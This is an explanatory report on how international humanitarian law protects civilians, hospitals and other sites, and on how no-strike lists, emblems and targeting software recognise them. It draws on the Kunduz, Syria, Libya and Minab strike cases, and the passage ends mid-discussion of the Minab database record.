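# Teaching autonomous systems to recognize and respect protected persons and sites

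## Who and what is protected, and three ways a machine can know it

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, is the treaties and custom that limit how armies and armed groups may fight. Its core texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states. Most of the Protocol's other rules follow from Article 48. It requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

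Soldiers and their lawyers used to do all of that sorting, but software now does part of it. Some programs propose targets, some weapons pick targets from sensor readings after launch, and AI agents can act inside computer networks. Each of these systems needs a way to find out that a building is a hospital or that a man on the ground is wounded, and something that makes it leave them alone.

### The protected classes

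The table lists the main classes, the articles that cover them and the events that end their protection from attack. The last column is important to a designer because the facts it covers can change between one look at a scene and the next.

| Class | Main articles | What ends protection |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Additional Protocol I, Arts. 50 and 51 | Taking a direct part in hostilities, for as long as that lasts |
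| Wounded, sick and surrendering people, soldiers included | Additional Protocol I, Arts. 10 and 41 | A hostile act or an attempt to escape |
| Hospitals, clinics, blood centres, medical stores | First Convention, Art. 19; Fourth Convention, Arts. 18 and 19; Additional Protocol I, Arts. 12 and 13 | Acts harmful to the enemy, then a warning that goes unheeded |
| Ambulances and other medical vehicles | Additional Protocol I, Art. 21 | The same as for mobile medical units |
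| Civilian medical and religious staff | Fourth Convention, Art. 20; Additional Protocol I, Art. 15 | Acts harmful to the enemy |
| Aid workers | Additional Protocol I, Art. 71 | The same as for other civilians |
| Schools, homes, places of worship | Additional Protocol I, Art. 52 | Becoming a military objective, usually through military use |
| Historic monuments and works of art | Additional Protocol I, Art. 53; Hague Convention of 1954 | Becoming a military objective through military use, which Art. 53 itself forbids |
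| Dams, dykes, nuclear power stations | Additional Protocol I, Art. 56 | Regular, significant and direct support of military operations, if attack is the only feasible way to end it |

Many of these protections also exist as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Every Casualty's *Victim status* cites the customary rules by number: Rule 25 for medical staff, Rule 31 for aid workers, and Rule 47 for people who are out of the fight.

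The definitions depend on purpose and conduct, and very little on appearance. Under Article 8 of Additional Protocol I, a medical unit may be fixed or mobile, permanent or temporary, so a tent that serves as a first-aid post for one afternoon counts. The "wounded" include newborn babies and expectant mothers. Schools have no article of their own in the Protocol, but Article 52 names them as an example of civilian objects. A civilian object becomes a military objective only if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

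### Four rules that shape any design

**The red cross, red crescent and red crystal show protection but do not create it.** Article 12 of the Protocol protects a civilian medical unit that belongs to a party to the conflict, that a party's competent authority has recognized and authorized, or that works under an authorized neutral state or aid organization. None of these conditions requires an emblem. The parties should try to make their medical units identifiable, and Article 12 invites them to notify each other of the units' locations, but the duty not to attack applies even without notification. Article 56 has a similar clause for the three orange circles that may mark a dam or a nuclear plant. A program may therefore count an emblem or a list entry as evidence of protection, but it may not treat the absence of both as proof that a site is unprotected.

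**Doubt counts in favour of protection.** If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to consider that person a civilian. If there is doubt whether a school, a house or a church is serving the enemy's military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, points out that this second presumption covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, which excludes means of transport and communication facilities, and that it concerns only their use, not their location or purpose.

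Countries differ on how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. Britain applies it only when there is "substantial doubt". Norway's manual weighs the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out, and Denmark's discusses cases in which the presumption does not apply. The United States and Iran never ratified the Protocol, and Israel never signed it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. In 2015 the US Law of War Manual denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed, but the Pentagon reversed this in July 2023. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected, but may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they judge in good faith on the available information and take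 feasible precautions. They may not attack on speculation, or only because a person is a man of military age. Nasu and Watts consider the presumption's status in customary law unsettled, and think the American wording goes further than the Protocol because it applies even when nobody is in doubt.

The American manual has no fixed standard of proof, but a model that outputs a probability needs a numerical threshold. Whoever sets the confidence level at which the software stops treating a building as a school is making a legal choice, and a level that complies with one army's manual could breach another's.

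**Attackers must verify.** Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. Even after approval, they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The American manual's examples of feasible precautions include checking the location against no-strike lists, reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, gathering fresh imagery, and confirming during the attack that the object in view is the intended one. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the standard depends on the means available. A force that can run an automated check in a second will find it hard to argue that the check was not feasible.

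**A hospital can lose its protection only through set steps.** Someone must first use it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy. The attacker must then give a warning, with a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate, and the warning must go unheeded. Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) sets out this sequence, and Article 13 of Additional Protocol I repeats it. Rao and Breitegger (2025), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), list installing a firing position, sheltering able-bodied fighters, storing ammunition, and running an observation post as harmful acts. Under the treaties, a hospital does not lose protection because staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, sentries guard the building, wounded soldiers are treated there, or rifles taken from those soldiers are still inside.

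An attacker may skip the usual warning to civilians when circumstances do not permit one. Rao and Breitegger stress that this exception does not apply to hospitals, even if a warning means losing the element of surprise. If the harmful acts stop, the attacker may not attack the hospital. If they continue, the building must still meet the two-part test for a military objective, and the attacker must still limit the harm to patients. Lawyers have not settled what it takes for a repeatedly misused hospital to regain the enemy's trust.

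An image classifier that lowers a hospital's protection score when it detects rifles at the door would therefore be reacting to something the treaties expressly permit. A camera also cannot show whether anyone gave a warning, to whom, or how long ago. People have to supply that information, and a system with no field for it cannot represent the rule.

### Where AI systems meet these rules

Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for people to approve. A person can still catch a hospital that the program missed, if the display shows enough information and there is time to check it. Armies also use such tools to help protect civilians. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian-protection center worked on an AI assistant during the same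 period in which it lost most of its employees and abandoned a database of records.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensor readings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, match a generalized "target profile". Mines fit this definition, as do some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The person who activates the weapon does not know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where, and so has to judge every possible strike in advance. This is manageable when the profile describes an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, but much harder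 when it describes utility trucks that enemy soldiers have borrowed, because fleeing civilians drive the same trucks. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and confines the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

Software agents face the same question in computer networks, where there are no physical markings to see. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the ICRC told a United Nations meeting that existing law already governs cyber operations involving AI, and urged states to consider whether increasingly autonomous tools call for further limits. A server that holds a hospital's patient records may be in a rented data centre and look like any other machine from outside. To help identify such systems, the ICRC is developing a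 digital emblem, which its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes as a way to signal protection in cyberspace.

### Lists, emblems and judgment

The list-based approach compares a proposed target with records that people made beforehand. The main record is the no-strike list, a military database of places that forces may not attack, with their coordinates and category. Aid groups contribute to such records through humanitarian notification, also called deconfliction, in which they give the warring parties their locations and movements. The comparison is simple and works at night, through cloud, and for buildings with no visible mark. It cannot detect anything that nobody entered, such as a clinic that opened last week, an ambulance between two addresses, or a family in a basement. A list can also be out of date, since a building's use may have changed after the last update.

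In the emblem-based approach, the system detects a mark that the protected party displays. The mark may be a painted red cross, a flashing light or radio signal of the kind that Additional Protocol I provides for medical transports, or a digital emblem on a server. Because a mark travels with its vehicle and needs no earlier exchange of data, this approach can cover a moving ambulance that a list misses. It fails when the mark is too small for the sensor, when smoke or rubble hides it, or when staff have left a building unmarked, perhaps because they fear that a mark will draw fire. Most civilians have no emblem to display, nor do surrendering soldiers. A mark can also be false, although Article 37 of the Protocol treats feigning protected status to kill, injure or capture an enemy as perfidy.

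In the judgment-based approach, the machine infers status from cues in the scene, such as stretchers at a door, children in a yard, or a man who has dropped his rifle. In principle, only this approach can protect people whom nobody has listed or marked, who are the great majority of those the law protects. But the machine has to infer facts that may leave no visible trace. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them, but if he is helping the other side, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. The two thefts can look identical on video. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands may resemble one who is about to shoulder it. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk.

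### Two errors, and two failures

A missed detection occurs when a system treats a protected person or site as unprotected. A false alarm occurs when it treats a lawful target as protected. The missed-detection rate is a share of all protected persons and sites, while the false-alarm rate is a share of all lawful targets. If a system is tested on 200 protected sites and 800 lawful targets, and it misclassifies 10 of the sites and 80 of the targets, its missed-detection rate is 5 percent and its false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Its overall accuracy is 91 percent, but that figure is of little use here, because a system that classified everything as a lawful target would score 80 percent while missing every protected site. Lowering the level of evidence needed to classify something as protected reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The doubt rule favors accepting more false alarms,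 though it does not specify how many.

Both errors concern recognition, which means knowing that something is protected. Respect means not harming it once that is known. Recognition failed in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Defense One (2026) reported was the result of faulty intelligence. Respect would fail if a target-ranking program correctly labeled a vehicle as an ambulance and deducted a few points for the label, but still ranked the vehicle first because a wanted commander's phone was inside. A better ambulance detector would not fix this. The program needs a rule that the label triggers a hold, an order to stop until a person has reviewed the case. A tester can measure recognition by checking whether the system identifies something as protected without being told, and respect by telling the system that it is protected and observing what the system does next.

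### The scale of the harm, and what recognition cannot cure

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recorded more than 10,400 attacks on health care in 29 countries and territories since 2018, with about 5,700 deaths, according to UN News' *An attack on healthcare every six hours, and no one held* (2026). In 2025 it counted 1,348 attacks and 1,981 deaths, according to Médecins Sans Frontières' *New report reveals shocking rise in attacks on medical care* (2026). CTV News (2026) reported that WHO had counted 914 attacks and 911 deaths in 2026 up to mid-August. WHO's counts include obstruction of care and psychological violence as well as strikes, although attacks with heavy weapons were the most frequent type this year.

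The standard source for aid workers is the Aid Worker Security Database, which the research group Humanitarian Outcomes maintains. Its *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) puts the number killed in 2025 at 350, down from a record 387 in 2024. Gaza accounted for 186 of those deaths, 68 percent of them by aerial bombardment, and Sudan for 71, mostly by small-arms fire. The total killed, wounded or kidnapped rose to a record 907, which the United Nations attributed partly to armed drones (Farge, 2026). Another 84 aid workers had died in 2026 by 19 August (IRC, 2026). The database leaves out health workers who have no tie to an aid agency (Humanitarian Outcomes, 2026), so its totals and WHO's cover different but overlapping groups. Road travel was the most dangerous setting in 2025, with 27 percent of violent incidents, and it is the setting that a list of fixed coordinates covers worst.

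We cannot tell from these totals how many of the dead a better safeguard would have saved. WHO verifies attacks but does not assign blame, as Dawn's *WHO decries impunity after 10,000 attacks on healthcare* notes. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, which keeps its own count, attributed about 81 percent of the incidents in 2024 to state groups. States are most likely to have no-strike lists and targeting software, so many of the forces involved could at least use technical safeguards. But knowing who attacked does not establish whether the attacker made a mistake.

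Better recognition cannot prevent deliberate attacks, because the attackers already know what they are hitting. A reliable hospital detector or an accurate list of clinics would even help someone who wanted to find these sites. Preventing such attacks depends on orders, discipline and the prospect of punishment, and the record there is poor. In 2016 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned attacks on health care in Resolution 2286 and demanded accountability. *A Decade of Failure* (Amon and Haar, 2026) reports the coalition's finding that the resolution had little effect on perpetrators' behavior over the following ten years.

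## Building and maintaining a list of protected sites

A no-strike list needs only names, coordinates and categories. Most of the work is keeping the entries correct and getting them to whoever is about to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since released by the Pentagon, sets out how the US military does this. Each regional commander owns the list for their region and should appoint one No-Strike Coordinator to run it. Entries go into the Modernized Integrated Database, an intelligence database that also holds records of military targets.

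### Gathering the sites

The coordinator first makes a rough list by querying the database, which gives each facility a five-digit code for its function (43410 for a hospital, 49640 for a nursery school, 77612 for a mosque), for every record with a code from a core set. Staff then look for sites missing from the database, concentrating on areas where the military already has targets. Failing that, they start with the national capital, then move to regional capitals, then to cities in descending order of size, and leave places with fewer than 20,000 people until last.

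Allied forces, other government departments and aid organizations also nominate sites, through the database or by phone, fax or e-mail. A good nomination includes the site's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, an outline of the perimeter, the number of people there and their working hours. If a site is at risk, the coordinator may list it before anyone has verified it.

Civilian data can fill gaps in a list of protected sites, but it is also incomplete. Health ministries keep national registries of facilities, often without coordinates. Maina and colleagues (2019), in *A spatial database of health facilities managed by the public health sector in sub Saharan Africa*, merged lists from 50 countries and islands and used several methods to locate the 98,745 facilities they found. Their database covers only the public sector, so it leaves out commercial clinics.

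OpenStreetMap, a map edited by volunteers, has building outlines as well as points. Herfort and colleagues (2023), in *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data in OpenStreetMap*, estimated that the map included more than 80 percent of buildings in 1,848 urban areas, home to 16 percent of the world's urban population. It included less than 20 percent of buildings in another 9,163 urban areas, home to 48 percent of that population. These figures cover all buildings, and volunteers may well map hospitals before houses. The health-facility map healthsites.io draws on OpenStreetMap, so agreement between the two does not confirm that an entry is right.

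The age of the information is harder to measure. A registry may list a clinic for years after it closes, and a volunteer's map shows when someone last edited an entry, not when someone last visited the site. The World Health Organization's HeRAMS surveys help because they record whether facilities in crisis countries are still standing and working. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for its list, so outsiders cannot tell how many clinics it is missing.

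### Coordinates, outlines and categories

Protected sites need the same positional accuracy as targets, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Analysts record a center point and the corners of the boundary, preferably from stereo imagery, which shows the ground from two angles. They may not rely on coordinates from imagery with 5- or 10-meter resolution when they use automated damage-estimation tools, because the resulting plots are too inaccurate.

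Rounding a site's coordinates can do as much harm as poor imagery. Rounding a latitude to three decimal places of a degree can put it off by about 55 meters, while a fourth decimal place cuts the error to about 6 meters. Checking software should therefore store each coordinate's precision along with its value.

The list needs each site's outline because a large building extends far from its center point. If a hospital is 150 meters long and the list has only its center point, a bomb aimed at one end would land 75 meters from that point, and a program that searched within 50 meters of the aimpoint would find no conflict. With the outline, the program would detect that the aimpoint was inside the hospital. The search distance also has to cover the reach of the weapon and the possible errors in the positions of the site and the aimpoint. If the blast is dangerous out to 60 meters and each position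 could be off by 10 meters, the program should flag any protected outline within 80 meters of the aimpoint.

Each facility then gets one of two sensitivity categories. Category I includes medical facilities, schools, places of worship, cultural sites, refugee camps, embassies, the property of aid organizations, and dams whose destruction would flood civilian areas. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, most power plants, fire stations and food stores. A protected building inside a military base gets its own record, and staff must assume it still serves its protected function unless they confirm otherwise. The instruction also allows entries for computer networks that serve a hospital or a water system. These networks are identified by internet address, and in 2015 staff had to enter them by hand.

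### Comparing, distributing and re-checking

Staff compare the no-strike list with the list of approved targets whenever either changes. Before an attack, they must check the target against the latest no-strike list, and they must separately check any target that comes up during an operation. They also look for typical database errors: a city-center coordinate entered instead of the site's actual position, two identification numbers for one building, a name attached to the wrong number, or a wrong function code.

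The list is distributed mainly through the database. Allied units that cannot connect to it get the list by web page, e-mail or military message, and commanders must make sure it reaches every level below them. Because these copies start to go out of date as soon as they are sent, a targeting program should display the date of its copy. It should not report a location as clear when no list is loaded, because searching an empty list returns the same result as a search that finds no conflict. It also needs protection against tampering.

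The instruction calls for "frequent and routine reviews" of the list but gives no maximum age for an entry. Imagery used to estimate collateral damage should be no more than 90 days old at the time of a strike, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. A footnote adds that this limit does not set a refresh schedule for the database. The age of a target record was at issue in the 2026 school strike in Minab.

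Removing a site requires more authority than adding one. Normally only the regional commander, a designated representative or a higher authority may change a site's status, and staff must record the date and the reason. They add a second record with a hostile function code and leave the protected one in place. If the site shows no sign of returning to its original use within 12 months, they should work to delete the protected record, though analysts keep the site under review. The removal procedure does not apply when intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or when troops are taking fire from the site. People have the least time to check in these situations, so a program should still display the protected record and make the user state which exception applies. Even under these exceptions, the law requires a warning before an attack on a hospital.

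### Humanitarian notification

Aid groups can notify the warring parties directly or through an intermediary, often the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, reproduces long extracts from a UN inquiry that describe the system OCHA ran in Syria. Since September 2019 it has had seven steps:

1. The aid group sends a standard form to a central e-mail address.
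2. OCHA plots the coordinates on a map and sends the map back.
3. The group confirms that the plotted position is right.
4. OCHA gives the notification a reference number.
5. OCHA sends it to the US-led coalition, Turkey, Russia and the chairs of an international diplomatic group on Syria, or only to the parties that the aid group names.
6. OCHA asks those parties to acknowledge receipt.
7. They acknowledge it.

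Before the change, OCHA forwarded whatever it received without checking it. The map step makes swapped digits and misplaced points easy to catch, since staff who work in a building can usually recognize it from above.

Notification suits fixed sites such as clinics. A truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour covers almost 7 kilometers in ten minutes, so its reported position is useless by the time an officer opens the message. A convoy notification has to give a route, a time window and a description of the vehicles, and someone has to correct it after every delay or detour. The attacker must then match a moving object on a screen with that plan. Convoys have been attacked even at their destination. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 December 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016) concerns one that was hit at Urum al-Kubra, near Aleppo, while delivering aid to a Red Crescent compound.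 In 2024 Israeli forces killed seven World Central Kitchen workers whose convoy had coordinated its movements with the army. Individual patients and displaced families mostly cannot use notification, because they have no fixed position and no organization to report it.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) opened a trauma center in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, in August 2011. According to MSF, it had 460 staff and 92 beds, and the number of beds rose to 140 in late September 2015 as casualties came in. The Taliban seized the city on 28 September. Early on 3 October, an American AC-130U gunship supporting US and Afghan special forces fired on the hospital for half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted 211 rounds, 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14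 of its staff.

The US military had known for years that the building was a hospital. It was listed as one on a military server in November 2012 and went on the no-strike list on 28 October 2014. One database called it "Kondoz Hospital (Kondoz) Spinzar", so a search for MSF's name might have missed it. MSF sent its coordinates again as the fighting spread, and at least 35 people in the American and allied commands received them by e-mail before the strike. MSF's review found the coordinates accurate, according to Civil Society's *Médecins Sans Frontières releases review a month after hospital bombing* (2015). Geographical Imaginations' *Surgical strike*, citing the same review, recounts that a UN liaison officer advised MSF in the days before the strike to stay within those coordinates because of the bombing.

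U.S. Forces-Afghanistan traced how the information failed to reach the decision to fire:

1. The planning procedure did not require anyone to consult the no-strike list or attach a map of it. The list was available, but the planners did not consider it, and no specific plan covered the night of 2 October.
2. The air headquarters had the hospital's location by 1 October. At 6:47 p.m. the next day it e-mailed the location to an officer in the gunship's crew, but nobody confirmed receipt. The message reached the officer's computer on the afternoon of 4 October.
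3. The crew took off 69 minutes early because troops were reported to be in a firefight, and so left without the usual briefing or maps.
4. A communications system failed on the way, which cut off the aircraft's only data link for no-strike information. The crew could have asked headquarters for it by voice radio but did not.
5. A controller on the ground passed the coordinates of a government compound that Afghan troops planned to raid. The crew had taken defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates appeared to fall in a field. The crew searched nearby, found a large compound about 300 meters away and asked whether it was the target. It was the hospital. The controller said yes within 15 seconds, although nobody on the ground team could see it. The crew neither sent the compound's coordinates nor compared them with the list.
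6. The aircraft later moved directly over the city. A crew member entered the original coordinates again, and this time the camera showed the correct compound, about 400 meters from the hospital. The crew asked for a description and heard of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital roughly fitted, and the crew went back to it.
7. One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to the air headquarters. Staff there did not acknowledge the message or plot the position.

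The aircraft opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF and UN staff began calling one military office after another at 2:19, but the commands took almost twenty minutes to understand which building the aircraft was hitting. One operations center asked the crew about its target without ordering a ceasefire, and the aircraft kept firing for another eight minutes.

The fifth failure matters most to anyone writing software. The request gave the correct coordinates for another compound, so checking them against the no-strike list would probably have raised no alarm. Only the position the gunship was aiming at matched the hospital. The check therefore has to use the actual aimpoint and run again whenever the aimpoint moves. It should also raise an alarm when the aimpoint is hundreds of meters from the requested position, even if the aimpoint matches nothing on the list.

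The list was not the only safeguard that failed. The crew watched the compound for 68 minutes and saw nine people doing nothing hostile. The ground commander declared them hostile anyway, and the investigation found that the commander and the crew had broken the rules on using force. A working list would have protected this hospital, but by the same reasoning they could have killed people in an unlisted building.

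MSF and the US military have disagreed about whether US forces failed to recognize the hospital or failed to respect its protection. CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, concluded that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital and that the errors were unintentional. The investigation named sixteen service members for possible discipline, and their punishments included letters of reprimand and removal from command. When MSF published its review in November 2015, its general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed intended to kill and destroy. He added that MSF did not know why, and could not see what had happened in the cockpit or the chain of command. The misplaced coordinates and the undelivered e-mail fit the American account, but that account comes from the force that carried out the strike.

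The main technical remedy was to store the no-strike database in aircraft systems. CENTCOM reported that crews now load it before takeoff, so a failed link no longer leaves them without it. Staff also verified the coordinates of MSF facilities and similar sites in Afghanistan, and commanders added the list to the planning procedure within weeks of the strike.

Strikes like the one in Kunduz have happened elsewhere. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe several strikes by the Saudi-led coalition on hospitals in Yemen that were on its no-strike list. Most of the attacks on hospitals there came from dynamic targeting, in which forces choose targets at short notice, and Devitt and colleagues argue that list checks designed for planned operations may work poorly for such strikes. An automatic check would help most in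 these cases, because a computer can search a loaded list faster than the crew can ask a question.

### Notified sites in Syria

In August 2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a Board of Inquiry into attacks in northwest Syria on sites that the UN supported or whose locations aid groups had reported. The Board examined seven incidents and reached conclusions on six, according to Security Council Report's *May 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The Board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had hit four of the sites: a school, a health center, a hospital and a child-care center. The Garden Island reported that the Board found it "plausible" that the government or its allies had also hit a second health center, and "probable" that armed opposition groups or the militant group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had hit a Palestinian refugee camp.

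The extracts in Hamza show that OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for the two health centers and the child-care center between four and fourteen months before they were hit, so wrong coordinates do not explain the attacks. The health center at Rakaya stood in the middle of a village. Barrel bombs fell about 100 meters from it on 1 May 2019, and two days later an airstrike landed 15 meters away and put it out of service. The Board found that the center was treating patients at the time, and it received nothing to support Syria's claim that armed groups had taken over every health facility in the province.

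The notifications were also poorly distributed. OCHA did not notify the Syrian government. It expected Russia to pass the information on, but the Board could not establish whether Russia had done so. OCHA sent nothing directly to armed opposition groups. The notification that listed the refugee camp, where eleven people died, went to the coalition and Turkey, but the Board found no sign that the groups likely to have fired on the camp knew about it. The notification also covered the whole camp, although an armed group had a strong presence there. The Board recommended that in future aid groups submit only specific installations inside a camp.

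The most serious objection to notification is that it shows people who want to destroy hospitals where to find them. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times investigations that found evidence of deliberate Russian and Syrian attacks on medical facilities. In *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem* (2020), the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect makes the related complaint that criticizing the notification system draws attention away from the people who dropped the bombs.

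Defenders of notification can answer that a government with aircraft and informants can find a clinic in the middle of a village without being told where it is. The notice also creates a dated record, and a party that has acknowledged it can hardly claim not to have known about the site. This answer works for well-known buildings but is weaker for a hospital in a basement or a cave, where secrecy may be the best protection available. The Board's recommendation allows for both cases, since it would have OCHA notify every party, including the Syrian government, unless an aid group formally asks it to withhold a site from one or more of them for security reasons.

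The inquiry cannot show whether notification made sites more or less likely to be hit. Guterres chose the seven incidents because an attack had already happened, and the Board did not compare notified sites with similar unlisted ones. Its findings do show that a site can be attacked even when the attacker has received its accurate coordinates.

### The cultural-site list in Libya

Notification had a better reputation after NATO's air campaign in Libya in 2011. Archaeologists and members of the Blue Shield, an organization that protects heritage in war, compiled coordinates of Libya's important cultural sites and passed them to military planners. Heritage specialists most often cite the case of Ras Almargeb, where government forces had placed radar vehicles beside a small Roman fort. Aircraft destroyed the vehicles, and specialists who visited in September 2011 reported only light damage to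 the fort. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff list the Libya operations among those whose lessons went into the 2015 instruction.

Libya was close to an ideal case for a list. Roman ruins do not move, change their use or appear suddenly, scholars had already mapped many of them, and NATO had strong political reasons to avoid hitting them. The praise for the list also comes largely from people who helped to make it, and nobody can know which ruins NATO would have hit without it. The example is good evidence that a list can work when the sites are stable and the attacker wants to avoid them, but it offers little guidance for a field clinic or for an attacker like those in Idlib.

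### A checklist for list failures

Each of the failures below leaves a different trace, and a tester can look for each one before an operation.

| Failure | How it shows itself | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | A search at a known clinic finds nothing, although the list is loaded and current | Visit or phone a random sample of working facilities and count how many the list lacks |
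| Wrong position | The entry falls in a field, on a road or at the city center, or two entries describe one building | Plot each entry on recent imagery and ask staff at the site to confirm the outline |
| Old category | The code disagrees with current use, such as a barracks that has become a school | Sort entries by the date of the last real check, and review the oldest and those nearest to targets first |
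| List not loaded | Every location comes back clear, or the copy has no date | Before departure, search for a site known to be on the list, then repeat with the data link switched off |
| List not consulted | The log has no search for the final aimpoint, or only one for the requested coordinates | In an exercise, move the aimpoint onto a listed site after approval and see whether the system orders a hold |

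## Checking old target records: the Minab school strike of 2026

In Minab, a city in southern Iran, American missiles appear to have hit the building that planners had chosen, whereas in Kunduz an aircraft crew confused two compounds. The planners had the Minab building on file as part of a naval base, but it had been a primary school for about ten years.

The strike came on Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran and the first day of the American and Israeli war against the country. The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Hundreds of pupils were probably inside the Shajareh Tayyebeh school when staff learned that bombs were falling on Tehran. Teachers phoned parents to come early, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The missiles hit at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia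 Inquirer (2026), while some children were still waiting to go home. They also hit at least six other buildings in the adjoining compound, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Counts of the dead differ. The research group Airwars identified 157 people by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or under and 26 were school staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168, with another 95 to 111 injured. A Bloomberg investigation in September also counted at least 123 children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter. Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died. AP reports 168, the number Iran's football team wore on pins at the World Cup, as the state media's total, while CNN reports it as the number of children killed, along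 with 14 adults. Airwars' count is the best supported, because the group matched individual names.

### Responsibility and the unreleased report

President Trump has repeatedly doubted that American forces fired the missiles. On 7 March he told reporters that "it was done by Iran" (The Intercept, 2026). On 24 June he said "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that pictures of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

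The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Video appears to show Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a munitions specialist quoted in NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) said the United States is the only country in the war that uses them. Within a week, the military's own assessment also pointed to an American strike, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. That assessment normally has a third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence on the target. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace it.

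A general from outside Central Command, which runs the war, led that investigation and submitted findings in April. On 19 May the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay closed until after the 3 November midterm elections. As of early December, the report does not appear to have been released. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

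Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame to another office. Their accounts agree on the central point, that the files listed the building as a military site, but they agree less on who should have noticed the error.

### How the school stayed on file as a naval building

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show roads connecting it to the rest of the base. A New York Times analysis carried by TribLive found that a barrier separated the building from the base by September 2016. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and identified painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings in a 2018 image.

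In 2019 one analyst recorded in a digital intelligence tool that the site seemed to have become a school, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report from June, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

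The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) also holds the no-strike list. A single wrong function code in it could both make the building appear as a possible target and leave it out of a coordinator's first search for schools. Staff would then find no conflict between the target list and the no-strike list, however often they compared them.

Later reviews did not fix the entry. In a letter of 13 July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that staff had looked at the site several more times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of the signatories, wrote in a second letter that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target. Each revalidation may have made the record look more reliable, since a recent review date suggests that somebody has checked the facts. A database should store the date of the newest image or report examined separately from the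 review date, so that rereading and approving a ten-year-old file does not make it look new.

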